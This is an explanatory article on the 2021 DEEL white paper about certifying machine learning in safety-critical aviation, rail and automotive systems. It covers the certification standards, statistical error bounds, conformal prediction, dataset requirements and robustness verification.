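# The DEEL white paper "Machine Learning in Certified Systems" (2021)

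## The white paper, its authors and the certification rules it examined

*Machine Learning in Certified Systems* is a 113-page white paper of March 2021 on the obstacles that keep machine learning out of safety-critical systems in aircraft, trains and cars. In machine learning, an algorithm produces software by adjusting a large set of numbers until the program's answers fit a set of examples. No engineer writes the rules that the finished program follows. Certification is the judgement, usually by an authority, that the evidence shows a system meets its safety rules. Those safety rules were developed for software that people write line by line. The white paper examines this mismatch, and its main product is a list of 31 open questions under seven headings.

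The white paper came out of DEEL (Dependable and Explainable Learning), a French-Canadian research project that aimed to give industry the tools to certify critical systems containing AI. IRT Saint Exupéry, a technology research institute in Toulouse, set up the certification workgroup. IRT Saint Exupéry (2021) described DEEL as a five-year, 30-million-euro project with 27 partners and 75 people.

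The workgroup started in April 2019. Its members knew different things, and much of the early effort went into closing that distance: Pagetti (2022), in *DEEL AI Certification workgroup*, counted 48 sessions in which certification experts from several industries explained their practices to one another and to AI researchers. The group finished a first version of the white paper in June 2020 and a second in February 2021, and posted it a month later. The 28 authors worked for eleven organisations:

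- the aircraft maker Airbus and its risk consultancy Apsys
- the engine maker Safran
- the electronics and defence company Thales
- the car maker Renault and the parts supplier Continental
- the French railway SNCF
- the defence procurement agency DGA
- the aerospace research laboratory ONERA
- the engineering consultancy Scalian
- IRT Saint Exupéry itself

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which certifies aircraft in the EU, took part in the review but employed none of the authors.

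The white paper covers only offline supervised learning, meaning training on labelled examples that ends before the system enters service. It does not cover cybersecurity. It covers implementation, the step that turns a trained model into code on a particular computer, only briefly because the workgroup thought existing standards could handle it. The workgroup did warn that reducing the precision of a model's numbers to fit a small computer can degrade the model.

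The white paper covers three sets of rules, including those for aviation. In rail, an independent assessor examines the safety case for a new system. One accepted argument, known in French as GAME, is that the new system is overall at least as safe as a comparable existing one. The railway software standard EN 50128 mentions AI for tasks such as predicting defects, but only at the lowest safety level.

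A new car model has to conform to national and international rules, but nobody certifies its individual pieces of equipment. Manufacturers adopt standards such as ISO 26262, which deals with failures, voluntarily. A newer standard, ISO PAS 21448, addresses systems that work as built but are still unsafe, such as a camera system that misses a pedestrian. Manufacturers who follow it classify driving scenarios as safe or unsafe and as known or unknown, then reduce the unknown unsafe ones as far as they can with acceptable effort. The workgroup pointed out that this approach means tolerating the limits of machine learning and trying to manage them. Neither rail nor aviation had adopted a similar approach.

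### How an aircraft system wins approval

The central safety rule for large aeroplanes in Europe is CS 25.1309, which appears with neighbouring rules in EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation*. Under this rule, a catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable" and must not result from any single failure. A hazardous failure condition must be "extremely remote", and a major one must be "remote".

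In numbers, "extremely improbable" means no more than one occurrence in a billion flight hours. Sassofia (2024), an aviation training firm, explains that regulators derived this figure from a target of $10^{-7}$ per flight hour for the whole aeroplane. They assumed "arbitrarily" that an aeroplane has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the target by that number, which gives $10^{-7}/100 = 10^{-9}$ for each.

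Engineers can estimate how often a pump or a circuit breaks, and combine the rates. A mistake in a program has no such rate, since programs do not wear out, so regulators instead infer something about the product from evidence of how people developed it. In a reply to comments on its guidance, EASA explained that for development errors it translates "extremely improbable" into a level of confidence in the development process. According to EASA's *Development Assurance Considerations in Product Certification* (2024), this confidence, called development assurance, comes from planned and systematic actions which substantiate that developers have found and corrected their errors.

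The two main standards are ARP4754A, which covers whole systems, and DO-178C, which covers software. Engineers following ARP4754A list the aircraft's functions, ask what would happen if each one failed, and grade the severity. They use that grade and the system's architecture to assign an assurance level from E (least rigorous) to A (most rigorous). The level determines how many of DO-178C's objectives a developer has to meet. EASA now recognises a successor to ARP4754A, ARP4754B (December 2023), but the workgroup examined the older version.

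| Assurance level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries, or a crew less able to fly the aircraft | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: much smaller safety margin or much heavier crew workload | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: inconvenience, such as a routine change of flight plan | 26 | 2 |
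| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

The largest increase in objectives is from level D to level C, where the number more than doubles. Much of the difficulty of certifying machine learning comes from the objectives added there.

A developer working to DO-178C writes high-level requirements (what the software must do) and, at the stricter levels, refines them into low-level requirements detailed enough to code from. The developer then writes the code and tests it. Links between all of these must run in both directions, so that a reviewer can trace any requirement to its code and test, or any line of code to the reason it exists.

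Test coverage analysis also checks the code against its requirements. The developer runs the tests derived from the requirements and looks for code that none of them reached. Such code can mean that a requirement or a test is missing, or that the program contains a function nobody asked for. At Level C the tests must execute every statement. At Level B they must also make every decision come out both true and false, and at Level A they must also show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself.

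### What the standards leave out

The workgroup argues that a machine-learning system's behaviour comes from its data, so developers have to collect, clean and label examples, choose a type of model, tune its settings and train it. These steps are not part of the older development process, and DO-178C, ISO 26262 and EN 50128 have no objectives for them. A developer could follow these standards faithfully and still give the certification authority no evidence about the steps that determined what the system does.

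*Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) reaches a similar view based on traceability, attributing the gap to the difficulty of mapping lines of code to requirements when a model is involved. In *Approach Towards Semi-Automated Certification for Low Criticality ML-Enabled Airborne Applications* (2025), Sridhar, Gupta and colleagues also start from the premise that DO-178C does not fully cover machine learning.

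In October 2021, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel offered at least a partial counterargument in their conference paper *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*. They concluded that a developer can meet every applicable objective of the existing aviation standards with a neural network, provided the system is at Level D. A neural network is a model built from layers of simple arithmetic units, and the trained numbers in it are its weights. Two of the three worked at the Technical University of Munich and the third at NASA's Ames Research Center. They fairly described the DEEL white paper as a detailed analysis of the challenges that proposes no solutions.

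Their own solution is to move training out of the software process. Systems engineers train the network and hand the finished model to the software team as a design. DO-331, an existing supplement on model-based development, already allows a model to be used this way. Since the network is only a sequence of simple calculations, programmers can write code directly from it, so the model counts as the low-level requirements. The high-level requirements stay in ordinary text, and engineers review them and test against them as usual.

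Dmitriev and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves some problems unsolved. Nobody can trace an individual weight to a requirement. Structural coverage is achievable but close to meaningless, because the code is a short run of arithmetic and the behaviour is in the weights; they cite an earlier experiment in which one randomly picked input executed all of the code. They also considered treating the weights as a configuration file, which DO-178C permits, but rejected the idea because the developer would then have to verify all the behaviour that the file produces. These problems remain, but they do not count at Level D, which has no objectives for low-level requirements or structural coverage.

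This refutes the workgroup's position less than it appears to. The workgroup had argued that the existing objectives are insufficient, and a developer can meet every objective on an insufficient list. It had also remarked that where the standards do apply, following them may not serve the intent of certification. The Munich route fits that remark fairly well. The software team meets every DO-178C objective that applies to its Level D system, but none of those objectives concerns whether the training images resemble the runways the aircraft will use. The Munich paper does show that the wording of the standards does not prevent certification of a function whose failure would be a minor nuisance.

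An authority might still not accept the argument. *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications Part II*, a talk on the same workflow, states that no recognised means of compliance exists for machine learning "even of low criticality". In *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation* (2026), Kirov described the new aviation standard for machine learning, ED-324/ARP6983, as still in development.

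The Munich case is noticeably weaker one level up, at Level C. In *Towards Design Assurance Level C for Machine-Learning Airborne Applications* (2022), Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel accept that traceability and coverage problems prevent approval under current standards, and propose to compensate with the architecture of the system. Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues then built an example, described in *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023), that reads airport signs from a forward-facing camera. Two networks of different design process each image. Different people developed them, in different programming languages and with training images from different flight simulators. A monitor blocks the output if the networks classify the sign differently or if the boxes they draw around it overlap too little. The team measured overlap as the shared area divided by the combined area, and set the minimum at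 0.32 to keep the system available more than 95% of the time.

The team checked 23 objectives that Level C adds to Level D. It met 14 directly and addressed another 4 by testing the model instead of the final code. For the remaining 5, which include tracing the low-level requirements and covering them with tests, its only justification was the second network and the monitor.

The same project also provides some of the best evidence for the workgroup's position. Existing practice gave too little guidance on datasets, so the team wrote its own requirements covering airports, weather, time of day and distance from the sign. It then tagged the images so that a reviewer could see how many met each requirement. The resulting table lists 228 images in fair weather and 48 in snow. The team had set out to work within the existing standards, but it had to create the kind of data objectives that the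 workgroup had found missing.

### Eight properties and seven challenges

The workgroup had no suitable objectives to apply, so it asked what properties a machine-learning system should have for an authority to be able to certify it. It settled on eight "high-level properties", which it judged necessary as a set but not sufficient.

| High-level property | Plain definition | Numbered questions in the white paper |
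|---|---|---|
| Auditability | How far an independent party can examine the work of developing and verifying the system | none |
| Data quality | How far the data are free of defects and have the desired features | 3 |
| Explainability | How far people can understand the model's behaviour | 5 |
| Maintainability | The ability to extend or improve the system while it still meets its unchanged requirements | none |
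| Resilience | The ability of the whole system to keep operating after a fault or error has occurred | 5 |
| Robustness | The ability to do the job on abnormal or unknown inputs, and to respond alike to similar inputs | 4 |
| Specifiability | How far a list of requirements can describe the system correctly and completely | 2 |
| Verifiability | The ability to determine whether an implementation meets its requirements | 7 |

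The number eight has no special standing. Pagetti's slides of a year later list eleven, with repeatability, provability and monitorability as extra entries.

The properties also made the workgroup's safety analysis possible. The workgroup had planned to examine each choice in the development process, ask what fault it could introduce, and trace that fault to its effect on the safety of the system. For example, if a designer sets all of a network's initial weights to zero, the units in a layer cannot learn different things from one another, and training goes wrong. The workgroup admitted that this case is trivial. In general, tracing a design choice through training to a hazard proved intractable because training is too complex and opaque. The workgroup instead asked how each choice affects an intermediate property such as robustness. The remaining link, from robustness to safety, rests largely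 on expert judgement.

That step-by-step review of the development process was one of three analyses. In another, the workgroup looked for technologies that authorities already certify despite similar difficulties, and asked whether the same methods would work for machine learning. It examined Kalman filters, which estimate an aircraft's position from noisy measurements, and two problems from computing hardware.

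The white paper examined how engineers estimate the longest time a program can take to run on a modern processor. The estimate is statistical, which makes it relevant to machine learning, but engineers back the statistics with knowledge of how the hardware and software work rather than treating the processor as a black box.

The other was the commercial processor itself, which is too complicated for its buyers to inspect fully. Authorities give weight to a processor's long service, widespread use and falling rate of reported defects. Every program that runs on a processor also uses the same precisely defined set of instructions, so experience with it in a telephone helps predict how it will behave in a cockpit. A neural network trained for one task on one aircraft has no such record, and its inputs may be far more varied. The workgroup concluded that the methods used for processors would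 hardly transfer to neural networks.

For its last analysis, the group worked in reverse, starting with techniques that already have some favourable property and asking which problems they could solve and within what limits. Its examples were decision trees, whose reasoning a person can follow step by step, and a neural-network version of the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance system that was small enough for researchers to prove certain safety properties.

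The workgroup arrived at seven main challenges. Six are high-level properties that kept nearly the same names. Auditability and maintainability have no chapters of their own because the workgroup thought that such properties could often be linked to one of the seven. It had also left in-service maintenance out of the document. The seventh challenge, probabilistic assessment, is new and adds five questions, bringing the total to 31. Safety engineers and machine-learning researchers both use probabilities but often define the key concepts differently, and a model's score on test data is not a failure rate of the kind CS 25.1309 requires.

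The workgroup linked each challenge to a step in a simplified development process. Probabilistic assessment arises when engineers first assess the hazards, and resilience when they choose an architecture. Specifiability arises when they write the component's requirements, and data quality when they select the data. Explainability and robustness arise during training, and verifiability at the end of the process. The group acknowledged that it made these assignments for convenience, since a challenge such as explainability can matter at several steps.

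### Certifying the process or the product

How an authority would use the eight properties depends on the kind of certification it practises. Most current standards are process-based, meaning that the developer provides assurance by completing a prescribed series of activities. Under these standards, the developer would demonstrate the properties during those activities, for example specifiability while writing requirements and robustness during verification.

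The alternative is property-based. The developer shows that the finished product has certain properties, by whatever means, and the authority certifies it on that ground. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began exploring this in 2016 under the name Overarching Properties, and by 2019 had reduced its list to three:

- **Intent**: the definition of the intended functions is correct and complete with respect to the desired behaviour.
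- **Correctness**: the implementation is correct with respect to that definition, under foreseeable operating conditions.
- **Innocuity**: any part of the implementation that the defined behaviour does not require has no unacceptable effect on safety.

None of these three refers to source code or requirements at two levels, which makes them attractive for machine learning. They are also too abstract to apply directly and have to be refined for each technology. The workgroup saw an opportunity to define a set of properties specific to machine learning. The hard part is proving that any such set covers everything certification is meant to ensure, and the group acknowledged that there was no consensus on such a set.

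The white paper did not choose between the two approaches and suggested that an authority could combine them. If a developer could formally prove all of a component's top-level requirements at the end, some of the intermediate steps might become optional. Weaker final verification would require more evidence from the earlier steps. Neither approach is easy to apply to a neural network. Showing innocuity, for example, requires identifying which parts of the implementation are needed for the intended behaviour, and nobody can do this for a network's weights.

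## Error rates, specifications and training data

"Probabilistic assessment" is the workgroup's name for the challenge of turning a model's error rate on test data into a figure usable in a safety assessment. *Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (Delseny, Gabreau et al., 2021) describes its chapter on this challenge as work in progress that may contain inaccuracies, and parts of it do need correcting.

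The chapter distinguishes two kinds of error. A systematic error has a definite cause and recurs whenever the same conditions do, so only a change to the design or the process can remove it. A random error occurs unpredictably but follows a probability distribution, as when radiation flips a bit in a memory chip. The car standard ISO 26262 deals with both kinds in hardware but only with systematic errors in software. The workgroup argued that a trained model makes random errors too, because training is a statistical process. It concluded that a model's specification should state an acceptable error rate, as a hardware component's does.

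The conclusion holds up better than the argument. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, points out that a model which has stopped learning always gives the same output for the same input, so its mistakes are systematic. Only the inputs arrive at random. The probability that a model $f$ fails is therefore the total probability of all the inputs $x$ that it gets wrong:

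$$\Pr(\text{failure}) = \sum_{x\,:\,f(x)\text{ is wrong}} \Pr(x)$$

Under this definition, a failure rate describes a model in a particular environment, so the same network can have different failure rates at different airports.

How much the model's error rate matters depends on the system's acceptable risk. Delseny and colleagues distinguished three cases. If the model's errors are much rarer than the acceptable risk, most of the risk comes from engineering mistakes, and the existing standards are enough. If the two rates are similar, developers have to control both engineering mistakes and model errors. If the model's errors are much more frequent, careful engineering under the standards will not help, and the system needs an independent safeguard that filters the model's mistakes.

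### From errors per image to failures per hour

Model developers count errors per image or per object, while safety rules count failures per hour. To convert between them, an engineer has to know how often the system makes a decision. Delseny and colleagues took the example of a car's pedestrian detector that fails once in 1,000 obstacles. In a city the car might meet one obstacle a minute, so

$$10^{-3}\ \text{per obstacle} \times 60\ \text{obstacles per hour} = 0.06\ \text{failures per hour},$$

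or one failure in about 17 hours of driving. In the countryside, with one obstacle an hour, the same detector fails once in 1,000 hours.

The city figure is 60 million times the aircraft limit of $10^{-9}$ per hour, which applies to the loss of a critical function such as flight control. Cars do not have to meet that limit. A system that makes one decision a minute would have to fail less than once in 60 billion decisions to stay within it.

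The multiplication is valid only if the error rate on the road matches the rate on the test data and the estimate of obstacles per hour is roughly correct. The figure of 1 in 1,000 also has to refer to whole encounters rather than single camera frames. The calculation counts every miss as a failure, although some missed pedestrians are nowhere near the car's path.

The workgroup rated a missed pedestrian as catastrophic and needless braking as only major, but the usual loss functions (the formulas that score a model's mistakes during training) do not distinguish errors by their effect on safety. One remedy is to weight each mistake by its expected harm. Aviation instead defines risk by severity and frequency, and the workgroup left open how to reconcile that definition with the weighting.

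Pai works the conversion in the other direction, from a safety target to a permitted error rate per image. The example is a system that warns pilots who are taxiing towards a No Entry sign. Its failure would have only minor effects, and the safety assessment allows the network to miss a sign in at most 2 out of 10,000 taxi operations. The network examines 12 successive images, and the system confirms the sign if the network detects it in at least 6 of them. If $p$ is the chance of a miss in one image and the images are independent, the chance of missing the sign altogether is

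$$\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}p^{i}(1-p)^{12-i}.$$

This stays within the target as long as $p$ is below about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, so a network that misses the sign in one image in ten would be good enough.

Successive video frames are not independent, as Pai acknowledges. If the network misses a dirty sign in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next. In the extreme case, where all 12 images succeed or fail together, a miss rate of 10% per image is also a miss rate of 10% per sign, which is 500 times the target. Pai responds that the formula only sets the requirements, and that the developer must verify them on real, correlated image sequences. That is fair, but it means a good score on single images cannot replace a test on whole encounters with signs, which are much harder to collect.

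### How much data a guarantee takes

These conversions presuppose that the developer knows the model's error rate in service. Statisticians call this the true risk, the average loss over every case the model could meet:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\left[L(f(X),Y)\right]$$

Here $X$ is an input, $Y$ is the right answer, and the loss $L$ is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Nobody can calculate the true risk without knowing the full distribution of inputs and answers. A developer can calculate the empirical risk, which is the average loss over the $N$ examples in a dataset:

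$$\hat R(f) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(f(X_i),Y_i)$$

Training works by lowering the empirical risk, so a model's score on its own training examples flatters it. The Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) bound limits by how much. It uses the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a type of model is: the largest number of points that models of this type can label in every possible way. With probability at least $1-\varepsilon$,

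$$R(f) \le \hat R(f) + C_1\sqrt{\frac{VC}{N}} + C_2\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{N}},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants. Delseny and colleagues applied this to a deep network with a VC dimension of $10^5$ and asked for a gap of at most $10^{-5}$. Taking $C_1$ as 1, the first square root alone requires $10^5/N = 10^{-10}$, so $N$ must be about $10^{15}$. A camera recording 30 images a second would take about a million years to collect that many. The workgroup called the approach theoretically correct but practically intractable.

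The workgroup also gave the VC dimension of one small network as 301, its number of parameters, but the two quantities are not the same. For networks of ReLU units, a very common type, the VC dimension grows roughly as the number of weights times the number of layers, times a logarithmic factor. A parameter count therefore understates the complexity of a deep network, and correcting the calculation would increase the amount of data required. This does not show that networks need $10^{15}$ examples to work well, because most of the older bounds, as the workgroup noted, fail to explain why deep networks perform as well as they do.

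There is a cheaper route, which the white paper passes over. If the developer tests the finished network on fresh examples that played no part in building it, the VC dimension drops out of the calculation. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which has no term for complexity:

$$N \ge \frac{1}{2t^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

Here $t$ is the tolerated gap and $\delta$ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. The No Entry signs, with $t = 0.012$ and $\delta = 0.001$, require 26,393 images. The workgroup's gap of $10^{-5}$ requires about 40 billion, which is still impractical but far below $10^{15}$. Fewer examples are needed if the model makes no mistakes in the test. In that case, about 300,000 examples support a true error rate below $10^{-5}$ at 95% confidence, and about 3 billion support one below $10^{-9}$. These figures all assume that the examples are independent and come from the same distribution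 as the inputs in service.

Aviation already certifies one statistical estimator, the Kalman filter. Its behaviour depends on empirical data about how noisy its measurements are, so a filter can be wrong even if its code is correct. The DO-229 standard therefore specifies in detail the type and number of tests, based on precise statistical models of satellite errors, gravity and the ionosphere. Doing the same for machine learning would require a separate standard for each function and comparable knowledge of the operating environment, but nobody has an error model for everything a camera may see. The Kalman filter is also a simpler case, because it has few inputs and contains a physical model of the motion it tracks.

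The workgroup's other two precedents, running-time estimates and off-the-shelf processors, apply no better to machine learning. Besides their service record, processors have the advantage that every test of the software running on them also partly tests the processor.

### Conformal prediction

In June 2022, members of the workgroup returned to the problem in *Can we reconcile safety objectives with machine learning performances?* (Alecu, Bonnin et al., 2022). They examined two practical examples from the rail and car industries and found the performance of machine learning far from what the safety objectives require. They then questioned several ways to reduce the error rate: combining different models, monitoring the model, allowing it to give no answer, using several successive observations, and conformal prediction.

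Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a range that contains the right one with a chosen probability, say 90%. The developer sets aside $n$ labelled examples, measures how wrong the trained model is on each, and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. The error at position $0.9(n+1)$, rounded up, is then used as the margin around every later prediction. If a new example comes from the same source as the ones set aside, its error is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so it exceeds the margin at most 10% of the time. The method works for any model and needs no retraining. The white paper had already mentioned it as an alternative to a network's own confidence scores, which look like probabilities but often don't match how frequently the network is right.

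Pagetti, in the workgroup's slides of March 2022, listed three guarantees that such methods might provide:

- **Average over training sets and future inputs.** This is the standard conformal guarantee. It allows for the possibility that one developer's data are unlucky.
- **Average over future inputs, for the training set actually used.** This is a stronger statement about the product in hand, and it takes more examples.
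- **A guarantee for the training set actually used and one particular input.** Pagetti called this the ideal, but it requires knowledge of the input distribution.

The last difference is serious for a landing system, because a detector could meet a 90% average by being right in clear weather and wrong on the one approach in ten made in fog.

With DEEL support, Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025) applied the standard guarantee to runway detection in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*. They trained two detectors to draw a box around the runway in images of an approach. A later stage locates the runway's corners inside the box, so the box has to contain the whole runway. The detectors reached 96.9% and 98.1% on a standard accuracy score that requires only sufficient overlap. When the team also required the box to enclose the runway completely,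 the scores fell to 0.8% and 1.3%. Adding conformal margins, which averaged between 7 and 12 pixels a side, raised them to between 53% and 57%.

The experiment revealed a defect that was not visible in the usual score, and a simple correction removed much of it. The guarantee was modest, since the team allowed an error of 30%, and the widened boxes enclosed the runway in 73.9% to 77.1% of cases. Much lower error rates would again require very large samples. Because the team divided the permitted error $\alpha$ among the four sides of the box, the ranking needs at least $4/\alpha - 1$ examples to yield any finite margin, or about 4 billion images for $\alpha = 10^{-9}$. Zouzou and colleagues also caution that the guarantee depends on the calibration images matching the conditions of use.

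Earlier conformal methods often covered only part of the detection task, such as locating the object, so *Sequential Conformal Risk Control for Safe Railway Signaling Detection* (Andéol and Masséna, 2025) applied a broader method to railway signals.

### The dataset as specification

An error rate can be measured only if someone can say what the right answer is. Delseny and colleagues illustrated how hard this can be with the word "pedestrian". One dictionary defines it as a person going on foot, which excludes people in wheelchairs. An engineer could write "person" instead, but the dictionary defines "person" as "human", and the search for a more basic term never ends. The workgroup granted that every definition outside mathematics has this weakness. The problem is worse in machine learning because developers use it where the gap between the concept and the available data is widest. For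 example, no list of requirements describes a human being in terms of the pixels a camera supplies.

Developers use examples, such as a few thousand labelled images of people on foot, in wheelchairs and behind parked cars, to specify what they could not put into the written requirement. For some functions, pairs of inputs and correct outputs may be the only possible specification. The workgroup concluded that the dataset is part of the specification and has to meet the same standards as written requirements, including correctness, completeness and consistency.

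A dataset can teach a model things that nobody intended, a difficulty that written requirements do not have in the same form. For example, a model can learn to treat snow in the background as the sign of a wolf, and so mistake a husky in the snow for one. The white paper left open how to find the behaviours that training has added, how to decide whether they are safe, and when to stop revising the specification in response. The collision-avoidance network ACAS Xu largely avoids the separate difficulty of defining the right answer, because it copies existing tables. Pagetti described it as the simplest situation for this reason.

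### Proving that data are representative

A dataset is complete if it covers the conditions in which the system will work. Statisticians call a sample representative if it contains the key characteristics of a population in similar proportions. Here the population is everything the system could encounter within its operational design domain, the conditions in which it is designed to work. A developer who does not know how that population is distributed cannot prove that the sample is representative, because there is nothing to compare it with. Delseny and colleagues accepted this as a limit in principle.

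It is also harder to check whether a set of images is representative. A statistician can compare the distributions of age and sex in a table of patients with a census, but photographs don't come with columns for such variables. The workgroup gave the example of a set of nearly 90,000 mammograms, which show the same part of the body under a calibrated procedure and differ mainly because of known factors such as age, genetics and body size. Researchers can divide the sample by these factors and correct some of its biases. The workgroup considered a similar approach futile for a camera filming an open scene, unless the developer severely restricts the operational design domain.

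As practical substitutes, developers can sample at random, sample separately within groups such as day and night, or rely on an expert's judgement. The workgroup also borrowed a stopping rule from ecology, where researchers keep sampling a habitat until the number of species found levels off. This levelling off is much better evidence that the data cover common cases than that they cover rare ones, which cause many of the accidents certification is meant to prevent. Developers can also recognise some gaps later, when the system receives inputs unlike its training data.

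Members of the workgroup disagreed about which data have to be representative. Some proposed requiring this only of the test set, because it supplies the performance figures for the authority. Others objected that developers would discover weak training data late and at greater cost, and that the process would lose a layer of verification. Hoeffding's inequality supports the proposal, since it applies to any finished model, whatever data it was trained on. There are also good reasons to train on an unrepresentative set, for instance to show the network dangerous situations more often than they occur in operation. An authority may still consider the greater cost and the lost layer of verification sufficient grounds for checking both sets.

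### Writing requirements for a dataset

Several members had already proposed a way to manage the problem. Picard, Chapdelaine and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification*, began with the navigation databases that aircraft already carry under the standard DO-200B. Completeness is easy to define for these: the database must contain, say, every runway and taxiway in France. No such list exists for images, so the team replaced it with three documents:

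- The **Dataset Definition Standard** contains about 50 general recommendations for any machine-learning system, for example that the recording equipment should be as close as possible to the equipment in service.
- The **Dataset Requirement Specification** states what the dataset for one particular system must contain.
- The **Dataset Verification Plan** gives a procedure for checking each of those requirements.

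The team tried this on a system that reads railway light signals from a camera on the train, a task that drivers now perform. Signalling belongs to the most demanding safety level in rail. The system is required to work day and night, so light level is an obvious feature to specify. Most features are less obvious. Drivers know that speed makes signals harder to read, but temperature might also affect a network, even though it hardly affects a driver.

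Picard and colleagues therefore traced the light from the signal to the sensor and asked what could alter the image on the way. The other factors they found were rain, camera vibration and the banking of the track, which tilts the signal in the image. This work requires experts in the railway, the recording equipment and machine learning.

To check the requirement on the height of the sun, a program computes the sun's elevation from each image's position and time, then counts the images in each elevation band. The dataset passes if no band differs from the specified distribution by more than 10%. The program needs a GPS position and a time stamp for every image, so the team has to write the verification plan before anyone starts recording. Another rule forbids splitting nearly identical frames from the same video between the training and test sets, since that would make the test too easy.

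*How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* describes a similar process for runway images, translating the system's operating conditions into image properties that developers can verify.

The railway method makes a dataset auditable, which is an improvement over collecting images until the scores look good, but it cannot establish that the specified distribution is the right one. The sun check compares the data with a histogram that experts wrote. If they misjudged how often trains travel toward a low sun, the dataset will reproduce their mistake and still pass. Checking features one at a time can also miss gaps in how they combine. For example, a dataset may contain enough images with low sun and enough with rain, but none with both. Picard and colleagues did not report whether a network trained on data built this way makes fewer errors.

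## Robustness, verification, explanation and fault tolerance

Even a well-specified dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the inputs a system will meet, so developers also need to know how a model behaves away from its examples. Delseny and colleagues divide a system's operating conditions into four zones. For a camera that finds the runway during a landing, they might look like this:

- **Normal operation:** the weather is clear, as in the training images, and the model finds the runway.
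- **Robustness:** there is rain on the lens, but the model still finds the runway.
- **Resilience:** the model fails in fog, but another part of the system detects the problem and the crew abandons the landing.
- **System failure:** the model fails and nothing else catches the mistake.

Robustness therefore belongs to the trained model, and resilience to the system around it.

### Robustness without complete requirements

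Under DO-178C, software is robust if it keeps working correctly when inputs or conditions are abnormal. Developers write requirements for the abnormal cases, then test the software with invalid values and failed inputs. This works for a speed sensor because engineers know its valid range and can specify what should happen outside it. Nobody can list all the abnormal images that a pedestrian detector might receive. Without that list, a tester cannot tell which inputs count as abnormal and has no specified response to compare with the model's output.

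Machine-learning researchers often study a narrower property that needs no such list. A model $f$ is locally robust at an input $x$ if small changes $r$ leave its answer the same:

$$f(x+r)=f(x)\quad\text{for every } r \text{ with } \|r\|<\varepsilon$$

An adversarial example, an input with a small change chosen to alter the answer, breaks this condition. In 2014, Szegedy and colleagues showed that noise too faint for people to see could make a network classify an unrelated picture as an ostrich. Researchers have since published hundreds of defences a year, and according to Delseny and colleagues, other researchers broke each one within weeks. Failing to find an adversarial example does not prove that none exists.

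Local robustness is also a much weaker requirement than the one in DO-178C, because it requires the model's answers to be stable under small input changes, but not to be correct. A model that mistakes a cyclist for a road sign, and keeps doing so when the image is noisy, is locally robust. The property also can't hold at every input. If it did, the model would give the same answer for every image, because any image can be turned into any other through a series of small steps, and no step would change the answer. Developers therefore have to choose where the property should hold, which is again a matter of specification.

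They also have to choose how to measure a small change. Common measures count the altered pixels, take the largest alteration, or compute the Euclidean distance between the two images. None of them matches human judgement. Take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which contains 150,528 brightness values between 0 and 1. Raising every value by 0.04 would be barely noticeable, but it moves the image a Euclidean distance of

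$$\sqrt{150{,}528}\times 0.04 \approx 15.5.$$

Erasing a distant aircraft that covers 8 by 8 pixels, and differs from the sky by half the brightness range, changes 192 values and moves the image only

$$\sqrt{192}\times 0.5 \approx 6.9.$$

A guarantee that covered the harmless brightening would also require the network to give the same answer when the aircraft had vanished.

Models can lose accuracy even when nobody has tampered with their inputs. The white paper cites researchers who built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, two standard image collections, by closely following the original procedures. The accuracy of existing models fell by 3–15% on the new CIFAR-10 set and 11–14% on the new ImageNet set. The researchers suspected that small differences in how people had labelled the images caused the drop. This is arguably more worrying for certification than adversarial noise, because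 the new images were meant to be equivalent to the old ones.

### Why ordinary tests reveal little

As the Munich team pointed out, a single input can execute all of a neural network's code, so code coverage is a poor guide to how the network behaves. The developers of the test tool DeepXplore proposed instead measuring the share of a network's units that the tests strongly activate. This measure is more demanding than code coverage, but a few images could activate every unit at least once, and the network's behaviour depends on how the units combine. Another method repeatedly alters images and keeps the ones that put the network into a new internal state. Delseny and colleagues left open which measure an authority should accept and when a developer may stop testing.

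Each test also needs a test oracle, a source of correct answers to compare with the model's output. People cannot label millions of images for every round of testing, and a program that labelled them reliably would probably need machine learning itself. Simulation avoids this problem because an engineer who places a stop sign in a simulated street already knows the right answer, but the developer then has to show that the simulated street is close enough to a real one. DeepXplore looks for images on which several networks disagree. This method needs no labels but misses any mistake that all the networks share.

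### Properties by design and properties proved later

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many inputs at once. Some proofs rely on constraints that developers build into the network before training. For example, a monotonic network's output never falls when a chosen input rises. This suits a quantity such as braking distance, which increases with speed and which a system must not underestimate. Suppose the true distance is $d$ and the network's estimate is $g$, both increasing with speed. For any speed $v$ between two grid points $a$ and $b$,

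$$g(v)\ge g(a)\quad\text{and}\quad d(b)\ge d(v).$$

A developer can show that the network never underestimates the distance anywhere in a continuous range with a finite number of checks, by confirming that $g(a)\ge d(b)$ for each pair of neighbouring grid points.

A Lipschitz network limits how fast its outputs can change as its input changes. If changing the input by $r$ changes each output score by at most $L\|r\|$, and the winning score leads the next by $m$, then no input change smaller than $m/(2L)$ can alter the answer. This gives a local robustness guarantee for each input with almost no extra computation. The difficulty is finding a small enough value of $L$. Multiplying the bounds for each layer gives a valid bound, but 16 layers with a bound of 2 each give $2^{16}=65{,}536$, which may be far above the true value. Delseny and colleagues warned that such bounds become uninformative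 for deep networks. They also wanted developers to check that the property still holds after they reduce the precision of the numbers for the aircraft's computer.

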